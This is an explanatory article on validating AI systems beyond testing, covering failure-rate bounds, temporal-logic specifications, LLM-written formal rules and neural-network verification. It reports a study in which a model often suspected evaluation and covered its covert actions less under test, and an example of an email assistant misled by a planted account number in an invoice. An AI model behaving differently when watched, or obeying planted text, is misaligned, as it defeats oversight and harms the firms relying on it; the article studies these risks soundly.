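# Validating combined AI systems beyond testing: proof, rare-failure estimation and runtime monitoring

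## What testing can and cannot show about a combined AI system

A combined AI system is built from different kinds of parts, at least one of them learned from data, and its behaviour depends on how those parts interact. The learned part may be a neural network that interprets images, or a language model that writes text and chooses actions. It works with rule-based planners, ordinary software and, often, physical equipment. Before anyone relies on such a system, somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable for its intended use, and most of the evidence usually comes from testing. Testing finds common failures well, but it is less reliable for finding rare failures and those that occur only when several parts are in an unusual state at once.

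Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. Information passes from sensors through networks and planners to physical action, and some of it can change or disappear at each boundary.

### An aircraft and an assistant

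An aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera is an example of a combined AI system. Several times a second, the camera photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the painted centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller, which is a short piece of ordinary software, turns these two numbers into a steering command. The aircraft then moves, which changes the next picture. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's outputs affect its later inputs. One bad estimate may do no harm, because the next picture corrects it. But if a low sun casts a shadow beside the line and causes the same error in fifty pictures in a row, the aircraft can end up on the grass.

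The other example is an assistant that handles a small firm's email and payments. A language model reads the user's request, incoming messages, attachments and account records, then proposes actions such as sending a reply or paying an invoice. Ordinary software carries out these actions through a mail service and a bank's payment interface, and enforces rules such as a spending limit. This system is also a closed loop, because the model later reads the replies to its emails. The system can fail even when every conventional part works as designed. For example, an invoice might contain a sentence giving a new account number for the supplier, when the account actually belongs to a thief. The mail service delivers the invoice, the model copies the number, and the payment software confirms that the amount is under the limit and sends the money.

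Verification means checking a system against a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validation is the broader task of judging whether the system, including its specification, suits its real use. If a specification requires an aircraft to stay within three metres of the centreline, an aircraft that always does so passes verification, but it fails validation at an airport where three metres is too far. Testing means running the system on selected cases and observing what happens, and it can serve either purpose.

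These definitions fit the assistant less well than the aircraft. In *Safety Beyond Verification* (2024), Srivastava and Fainekos observe that conventional verification and validation compare a system with properties its designers wrote down. Users give a digital assistant tasks its designers never saw, so nobody can list the expected behaviours in advance. Designers can still verify properties that must hold in every task. Srivastava and Fainekos regard these properties as necessary but clearly insufficient.

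### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials without a single failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

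(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. At 95% confidence, a hundred trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6. When failures occur at a steady rate over time, hours or miles replace trials.

| Target to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Failure-free experience needed |
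|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
| 1 failure in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks |
| 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

The last target comes from civil aviation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite it as the most frequently quoted requirement for catastrophic failure conditions in airliners. The requirement excludes software faults, which they think is unreasonable. The target is not extravagant, because even if a critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

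In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a laboratory testing one specimen should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for one failure. Testing 10,000 specimens in parallel would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but a single observed failure would still make for very poor statistics.

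Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian method, which combines the test results with the observer's prior beliefs. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. After a thousand hours without failure, it therefore has an even chance of surviving another thousand, and only a 9% chance of surviving another ten thousand. An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim more. But in their example, someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have believed much the same before the test, because the testing adds almost nothing.

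All of this assumes that the system does not change. When a test reveals a fault, the run of failure-free tests ends, and the engineer's repair may introduce a worse fault. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are the first to be found and repaired. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. A retrained neural network is a harder case than a repaired program, because retraining can change the network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault.

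### The mileage of self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. When the report was written, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

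Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the mileage that RAND asked for ten years ago. Tesla's 10-billion-mile figure is much larger, but it belongs to a system that a human driver supervises. Electrek put the mileage of Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin at roughly 800,000 through February 2026. What we can conclude from Waymo's mileage depends on the kind of failure.

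Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 55 fewer. This implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With three observed failures, the constant in the 95% confidence bound rises from 3 to about 7.75, which gives at most 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, against a human benchmark of 21. The mileage is therefore ample to show that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, if Waymo's own benchmark is fair. It is too small to show the same for deaths alone. Even if none of the three crashes killed anybody, the bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about equal to the human average that RAND used. That average covers every kind of American road and vehicle, while Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets.

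Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but notes that it depends on the system and the way people use it staying the same, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list. Waymo has moved into new areas over the years and approves its software release by release, so any single release may not have driven all 271 million miles.

### How combination multiplies the cases

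Instead of running random trials, a tester may try to cover every relevant case once. For the aircraft, suppose that ten conditions matter for each of five components: ten kinds of light for the camera, ten states of the painted line for the network, ten speeds for the controller, ten degrees of wear for the steering gear and ten grades of wetness for the tyres. That makes 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. At a minute each, they take 69 days to test, which is feasible in a simulator. With ten components, there are ten billion combinations, which take 19,000 years. The number also grows if conditions change during a run. If the five conditions may change just once, each of the 100,000 combinations before the change can be followed by any of 100,000 after it, which again makes ten billion cases.

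Testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions. For five components with ten conditions each, that takes at least 100 runs, compared with 100,000 to cover every combination. But 100 runs can include at most a tenth of the possible triples, so a fault that occurs only when low sun, worn paint and a wet surface are combined will probably go undetected. Random selection is no better at finding a single bad combination, since 1,000 runs drawn uniformly from the 100,000 will miss it 99% of the time.

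Testing every point on the grid still leaves the cases between points untested. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, but a digital system's output can jump when an input changes slightly. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why success in two neighbouring cases is weak evidence about the cases between them. For the assistant, it is unclear what the grid would even be, because its inputs are texts and nobody has a list of which features of an email matter.

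Testing components separately and multiplying their failure rates gives a reliable failure rate for the whole system only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined this for three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system would then fail in about one hour out of a hundred million. Without independence, the probability of failure in that hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

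Testing cannot establish the independence either, at least at these levels. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours, far more often than independence would predict. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. Where failures are frequent enough to count, the evidence is against independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than the independence model allowed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written versions fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second language model that reviews the assistant's payments has the same weakness, because an invoice that misleads one model is more likely than most to mislead the other.

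### Why more tests do not cure a biased choice

Besides being too few, tests can be the wrong ones, and running more of them then only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The quantity that matters is the probability of failure in real use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that cause a failure. The operating conditions are the situations in which the specification is claimed to hold, and the operating distribution is how often each situation arises. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate in use only if the trials are drawn from the operating distribution.

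A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the aircraft taxis in clear light 95% of the time and fails there once in 10,000 runs. In the remaining 5%, the sun is low and it fails once in 20. Its true failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.26%. A team that tests only in clear light will find a rate of about 0.01%, which is 26 times too low. If it completes 3,000 runs without a failure, as it will about three times in four, the 3/n rule gives an upper confidence bound of 0.1%, still well below the true rate. A team that does half its runs in low sun to look for failures will find a rate of about 2.5%, nearly ten times too high. Testing this way helps find faults, but the team can't treat its failure count as the rate in use unless it knows how often each condition occurs in testing and in use and reweights the results, a technique called importance sampling.

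Running the assistant a thousand times on one request measures how much its answers to that request vary, but those runs are not a thousand independent samples of the work users will bring.

Testing a learned component introduces two biases that testing a thermostat does not. One comes from leakage. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, which can include published test questions. If 30% of a benchmark has leaked, and the model answers all the leaked questions correctly from memory, a true failure rate of 10% appears as 7%. Adding questions from the same source does not correct this underestimate.

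The other bias arises when a model can tell a test from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to its task, and the rate of covert actions in their test environments fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

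It is hard to know how much of a test result may not carry over to use. If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate is half the rate in use. If it recognises all of them, a clean record is compatible with any failure rate, however large n is. The aircraft's network has no comparable ability worth worrying about. For the assistant, this may well be the more serious of the two biases, because writing fresh questions is easier than building a fake bank, with fake suppliers and months of plausible correspondence, that a capable model will take for a real one.

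### Systematic and unbiased evidence

These limits suggest that a method must produce systematic and unbiased evidence to do better than ordinary testing. Evidence is *systematic* when an argument covers every case in a stated set. It is *unbiased* when the result does not depend on who chose the cases or how they were sampled, which is one reason to want an assessor who is independent of the developer. For an estimate, unbiased means that its average over repeated sampling equals the true value for the stated operating distribution. Chance still affects any single sample, and a confidence bound accounts for that.

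Evidence can be systematic without being unbiased, or the reverse. A proof that the aircraft stays on the taxiway from every starting position in clear light is systematic, but it is biased as evidence about all taxiing if someone chose clear light because the network does well in it. A hundred thousand tasks drawn at random from the assistant's real workload are an unbiased sample, but even if all of them succeed, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of one in 33,000 and doesn't show which tasks would fail.

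Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the limits of several validation methods. Testing and simulation are widely used but carry no formal guarantee. Formal verification gives guarantees, but it scales badly and struggles with properties that have no mathematical form. Statistical verification gives guarantees that hold only with a stated probability. Runtime monitoring checks the system in actual use, where the correct answer is often unavailable.

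## Writing down what the system must do

Proofs, failure estimates and runtime monitors all compare a system with its specification, so a mistake in the specification carries over into every later result. To write a specification, the validator lists the harms that matter, turns each into a property checkable against a record of what the system did, states the operating conditions, and records every assumption about the world that those properties depend on.

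For the assistant that handles a firm's email and payments, three entries might look like this:

| Harm | Property | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's details reach a stranger | The assistant sends no personal data to a recipient outside the approved list | Each address on the list still belongs to the person it names |
| A thief or a mistake drains the account | Transfers to any one recipient total at most £5,000 a day | The bank executes each transfer once and reports it correctly |
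| The assistant keeps acting after its user has withdrawn permission | The assistant sends nothing once the user has revoked its access | The revocation signal arrives, and nothing can leave by a route that bypasses it |

The operating conditions might be one firm, one bank account in pounds, email in English and only one copy of the assistant running at a time. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it, two copies that each keep their own running total could together pay a recipient £10,000.

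Even the plain wording of the cap leaves questions open. If "a day" means a calendar day, the assistant may pay £5,000 at ten to midnight and another £5,000 twenty minutes later. If "recipient" means an account number, a supplier with three accounts can receive £15,000. The firm's owner has to settle these questions, because otherwise a programmer will later guess the answers.

A precise property can still be the wrong one. If the thief behind the false invoice asks for £5,000 every working day, the assistant can pay him £100,000 in four weeks without breaking the cap. The cap limits the daily loss from a fraud but doesn't prevent the fraud. To prevent it, the owner needs another property, perhaps that the assistant pays only accounts a person has confirmed by telephone.

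### The cap and the revocation rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about traces, the recorded sequences of a system's actions and observations. In its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), a basic statement such as "the assistant sends something" is either true or false at each step. The usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine basic statements, and four operators relate them to time:

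- G a: a is true now and at every later step.
- F a: a is true now or at some later step.
- X a: a is true at the next step.
- a U b: b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that.

The revocation rule then becomes

G (revoked → G ¬send).

If the user revokes access at any step, the assistant sends nothing at that step or afterwards. The trace "send, revoke, read" satisfies this requirement, and "send, revoke, send" violates it at the third step.

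As written, the ban is permanent, even for a user who revoked access by accident. To lift the ban once access is restored, we can use the "weak until" operator, written W: G (revoked → (¬send W restored)). Replacing W with the ordinary "until", written U, would also require access to be restored eventually, so a firm that dismisses the assistant for good would violate the rule.

The specification also has to define "send". The assistant may hand an email to the mail server one second before the user revokes access, and the server may deliver it one second after. This breaks the rule if "send" means delivering the email, but not if it means handing it to the server. Either definition is defensible, provided that the proof, the tests and the enforcing software all use the same one.

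The cap needs arithmetic, which LTL lacks. Let paid(r, t) be the total paid to recipient r in the 24 hours up to and including step t:

paid(r, t) = Σ amount(i), over all transfers i to r with time(t) − 24 h < time(i) ≤ time(t).

The policy is then G (paid(r) ≤ £5,000) for every recipient r. Ordinary software keeps the total, and the formula uses only whether the comparison is true or false at each step. Because the total covers a rolling 24 hours, payments made just before and just after midnight count towards the same limit.

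Deadlines cause a similar difficulty. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of industrial requirements, excluded those with explicit timing, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL cannot express them. Engineers of physical systems often use signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and clock intervals. If y is the taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, G (|y| ≤ 3) keeps it within three metres, and

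G (|y| > 2 → F[0,5] |y| ≤ 1)

requires that whenever it is more than two metres off, it comes back to within one metre in five seconds or less.

All three of the assistant's policies are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. An assistant that does nothing satisfies them. A useful specification therefore adds liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as G (request → F answer). No unfinished trace can refute that formula, since the answer might still come, so the validator can set a deadline or evaluate only finished tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, defines agent safety on finite traces because an agent's plan ends.

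### When a formula rests on a judgement

The rule on personal data is just as short:

G ((send(m, r) ∧ personal(m)) → approved(r)).

Suppose a rule allows the assistant to send messages containing personal data only to recipients on an approved list. The only hard part is deciding whether a message contains personal data, and writing the rule in formal logic doesn't make that easier. A program can search for card numbers and dates of birth, but it is much harder to recognise that "she'll be back in April, after the operation" discloses a colleague's health to anyone who knows which colleague is away.

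In practice, a classifier decides whether a message contains personal data, so a proof can show only that no message *flagged by the classifier* goes to an unapproved recipient. If the classifier misses 2% of messages with personal data, the assistant can leak all of those without violating the proved property. Another substitute is to track where text comes from and forbid sending anything copied from the customer database to unapproved recipients. Software can check this rule exactly, but the rule misses personal details that arrived by email and blocks harmless text stored in the database.

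Perception raises the same problem, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels in a way that covers a person on crutches, a child half hidden by a van and somebody in a carnival costume. A specification of the whole system can avoid this by referring to the physical world. A surveying instrument can measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline, so |y| ≤ 3 has a clear meaning without any definition of what a centreline looks like. But proving something about the network alone requires specifying the pictures for which its estimate must be right, and nobody can write down the set of all pictures the camera might take.

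Researchers therefore use substitutes. The most common one starts from a known example. Take a picture x with a known label, and require the network to give the same label to every picture x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than a small amount ε:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, label(x′) = label(x).

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes many specifications of this kind. One group uses small colour pictures made of 3,072 numbers and sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A proof for one picture then covers up to 3³⁰⁷² others, all of which look the same to a person. A shadow beside the centreline changes many pixels by far more than one step, so it falls outside the specification, as does every pedestrian who isn't in one of the examples.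 Robustness also doesn't imply accuracy. The two networks in that group label only about 60% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

Another of the competition's benchmarks resembles the taxiing aircraft example. It joins a steering network to a second network that generates taxiway pictures from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values between −0.8 and 0.8 representing changes in the surroundings. The specification requires the steering output to stay within a margin of a simple linear formula for all inputs in a stated range. This is much closer to what an engineer wants to know, because the range covers positions and headings instead of pixel noise. However, the specification doesn't cover pictures that the generator cannot produce, so if the generator never learned to draw snow, a proof gives no assurance about steering in snow.

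For text, specifications based on small changes to characters or words don't work well, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The safeNLP benchmark in the same competition instead represents each sentence numerically as a point, and sentences with similar meanings usually lie close together. The specification requires a classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a box drawn around the points for a sentence and some of its paraphrases. The classifier is tiny, with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

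Even so, the box can miss paraphrases that nobody thought of. It may include sentences with a different meaning, and many of its points correspond to no sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, so a handful of paraphrases gives little information about most of it. The proof also does not cover the much harder step of turning words into those 30 numbers, which happens before the classifier.

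### Letting a language model write the formulas

Few people can write temporal logic, so an obvious approach is to have a language model translate requirements written in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues conclude that this translation is the field's bottleneck, and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. A wrong translation is worse than none if a verifier then reports that the system satisfies it.

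Those two percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). They had models translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a formal language for giving a planning program the starting situation and the goal. To compare a translation with the correct version, they turned both into graphs of objects and facts, added any facts that every reachable goal state must contain, and checked whether the graphs matched apart from the names. Of the files written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a task that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the task in the text. A version of Google's Gemma 2 that they trained to do this translation reached 34.2% on the last measure.

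These figures are a weak guide to what models can do in 2026, because the models tested date from 2024 and the tasks come from three toy worlds of stacked blocks, carried balls and painted tiles. Many of the errors were also largely formal, because the models kept adding object types that the given world did not use. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored that mistake.

Newer work still shows a gap between form and meaning. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that accepts a translation only if it is grammatical, fits the given world, has a solution and passes a check by a second language model. The pipeline returns rejected translations with comments and allows up to three attempts in all. Accepted translations still often differed from the reference version. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude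 Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, especially on tasks with times and quantities.

Results are better for temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. On the first attempt, GPT-5 mini was right 63% of the time and GPT-5.2, the best of the six, was right 83% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with 83% accuracy would translate all three of the assistant's policies correctly 57% of the time.

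The errors were unevenly spread, and the models got one requirement right in only 17% of attempts. That requirement permitted a manual override except under two conditions, and the models typically wrote a formula meaning "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". That formula does not forbid the override when one of the conditions does hold. The same mistake in the revocation rule would give G (¬revoked → may_send), which an assistant can satisfy while still sending email after its user has revoked access.

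A validator who can't read the formula can still catch this error by writing a few short traces before asking for a translation, some that the rule should allow and some that it should forbid. A program then evaluates the formula on each trace. The trace "revoke, send" exposes the reversed condition. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend having the model explain the formula and using a tool that draws it as a timeline. Asking the model again and checking whether its answers agree is less useful. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same correct rule in different ways.

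Grammar checkers don't solve the problem either. In *LTLGuard* (2026), added tooling raised the small model Mistral-7B's share of grammatical formulas from 10% to 93%, but only about 40% had the right meaning.

### From an agent's instructions to Cedar rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried translation on a more realistic scale. They translated into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules that permit or forbid a request. Their pipeline reads an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and any policy documents. Ordinary software derives a list of valid actions and data fields from the tool definitions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes candidate rules. A deterministic checker then looks for bad syntax, unknown fields, contradictions and rules with no effect, while a second language model checks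 whether the rules match the original text. Gemini receives feedback from both.

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on an agent that works with medical records. Other researchers had written a policy of 88 rules for the agent and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent through their own Cedar rules and some that Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed from the earlier researchers' code. In one set of 300 ordinary runs, the hand-programmed checks found no violations, while the Cedar rules blocked 167 runs. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that the Cedar rules have wider coverage.

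Across the three sets of ordinary tasks, 259 runs tried to change a record, and Cedar blocked 253 of them. This high block rate could equally mean that the rules are too strict. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before any change. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so its tasks may never have given the agent a reason to do either. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job, so the block rate alone cannot show whether the translation is good or forbids nearly everything. The deterministic checker cannot show this either, because a rule can be consistent and well formed but still wrong.

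Cedar also evaluates each request independently of earlier ones. To enforce the cap and the revocation rule, other software would have to supply the running total and the user's current permission status with every request. The correctness of that software is another assumption to record.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for using specifications. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings can behave, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

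The world model can allow every outcome that might occur and some that never will, so it need not predict exactly what will happen. For the cap, it might allow the bank to execute a transfer at once, three days later or never. If the assistant respects the cap in all of those cases, it respects the cap with any real bank that behaves in one of those ways. But if the bank sometimes executes a transfer twice after a lost connection, its behaviour falls outside the model, and a recipient can get £10,000 even though the proof contains no error. Showing that the model covers everything the bank can do requires evidence about the bank, which a proof about the model cannot provide.

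Andrew Dickson makes this objection in general terms in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees about the real world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the same objection about biology, where much of what RNA does in the human body is still unknown. The speaker favours formally verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

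Defenders have several replies. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. An advocate of provable safety, commenting on Dickson's post, argues that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable, even though no method can verify every possible program. Another commenter strongly supports software that carries its own proofs but finds the proposals Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic. In *Provably Safe AI*, also a FAR.AI talk, the speaker describes extracting the algorithm a neural network has learned, rewriting it as a Python program and proving that the program adds numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data.

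That last example shows that an opaque network need not stay opaque, but it doesn't show that the world can be modelled, because addition has an exact definition and needs no world model. The reply about limited detail is stronger. It works best for properties like the cap and the revocation rule, where the relevant world consists of a clock, a payment interface and a permission setting, all of which engineers can study, restrict and monitor for surprises. It works poorly for a specification such as "the assistant harms nobody", because the world model would have to include the people who read the assistant's emails.

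Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. He shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no method can solve every case quickly if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured. But engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems. For the assistant, the missing definition of personal data is a more immediate obstacle than computing time.

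## Proving properties of a neural network

A specification for a neural network consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network meets the specification. It computes with the whole set of inputs at once instead of running the network on each one, and it returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no answer.

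Neural networks are suited to proof because each neuron performs a simple calculation. It multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed function. The most common function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a verifier could determine whether z was positive or negative for every neuron, the network would reduce to a linear formula whose output would be easy to bound. The difficulty comes from undecided neurons, whose sum can be positive or negative depending on the input.

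### Bounding every neuron

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

If a and b are two cameras' estimates of the aircraft's position across the taxiway, y is the distance between them. A person can see that y never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to derive this from the formula.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper bound on each quantity through the network. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for ReLU(b − a), so y ≤ 2. This bound is sound, but it is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. Reaching 2 would require a − b and b − a to both equal 1, which is impossible.

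Linear relaxation does keep that record. It encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines and writes the lines in terms of the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Both neurons here have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2, and

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which proves the property.

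The straight lines only approximate ReLU. At z = 0, the upper line gives ½, while ReLU gives 0. This doesn't loosen the bound on y, but it does loosen the bound on the sum s = y + a + b. Since y is the difference between the inputs, s is twice the larger input and never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic gives s ≤ 4, and linear relaxation gives s ≤ 1 + a + b ≤ 3. The network therefore satisfies a specification that requires s ≤ 2, but neither method can prove it. The problem grows in a deep network because loose bounds in one layer widen the bounds in the next.

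### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem on the sign of a − b:

- If a ≥ b, the first ReLU passes on a − b and the second gives 0. Then y = a − b ≤ 1, and s = 2a ≤ 2.
- If b ≥ a, the roles are reversed. Then y = b − a ≤ 1, and s = 2b ≤ 2.

The two cases cover every input, so both properties hold.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on s |
|---|---|---|
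| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 4 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 3 |
| Relaxation and a split on the sign of a − b | 1 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 2 |

Repeating this is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for a case and closes the case if the bounds satisfy the specification. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, splits the case in two and bounds each half. Each split adds a constraint, such as a ≥ b, that can also tighten the bounds on other neurons.

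Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, usually before they start splitting. If the specification required y ≤ 0.9, running the network on a = 1 and b = 0 would give y = 1, proving that the network violates the specification.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving both input ranges makes four squares, and interval arithmetic alone then proves y ≤ 1 in each. Where both inputs are at most ½, for example, neither ReLU can exceed ½. Splitting inputs works well when a network has only a few, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger networks.

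### How the cost grows

With k undecided neurons, there can be 2ᵏ combinations of signs. For k = 50 that is about 10¹⁵ cases, which would take 36 years to check at a million a second. Ten more undecided neurons would raise this to about 36,000 years.

Verifiers rarely have to check every case. Many neurons are decided from the start because their bounds lie entirely on one side of zero. Closing a case early also removes every case below it, so with 50 undecided neurons, closing one after ten splits avoids checking up to 2⁴⁰ others.

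No known method avoids exponential growth on every network, and the theoretical reason is that verification is NP-complete for networks like these. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) credits this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues.

One benchmark from the annual VNN-COMP competition shows why verification is hard by encoding logic puzzles as networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of these outputs counts the failed clauses, and further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Determining whether the count can reach zero solves the puzzle, and a fast method for solving every such puzzle would show that P = NP.

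The theorem concerns the worst case. The benchmark has 100 of these networks, made from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven tools ranked in the 2025 competition settled all of them.

### Results from VNN-COMP

In the competition, an instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. The tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets zero for no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 94% of the time. All benchmarks count equally toward the final score.

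Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, ranked first among the remaining seven tools. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor and adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to get the tightest bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it settled 2,575 of the roughly 2,700 instances in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

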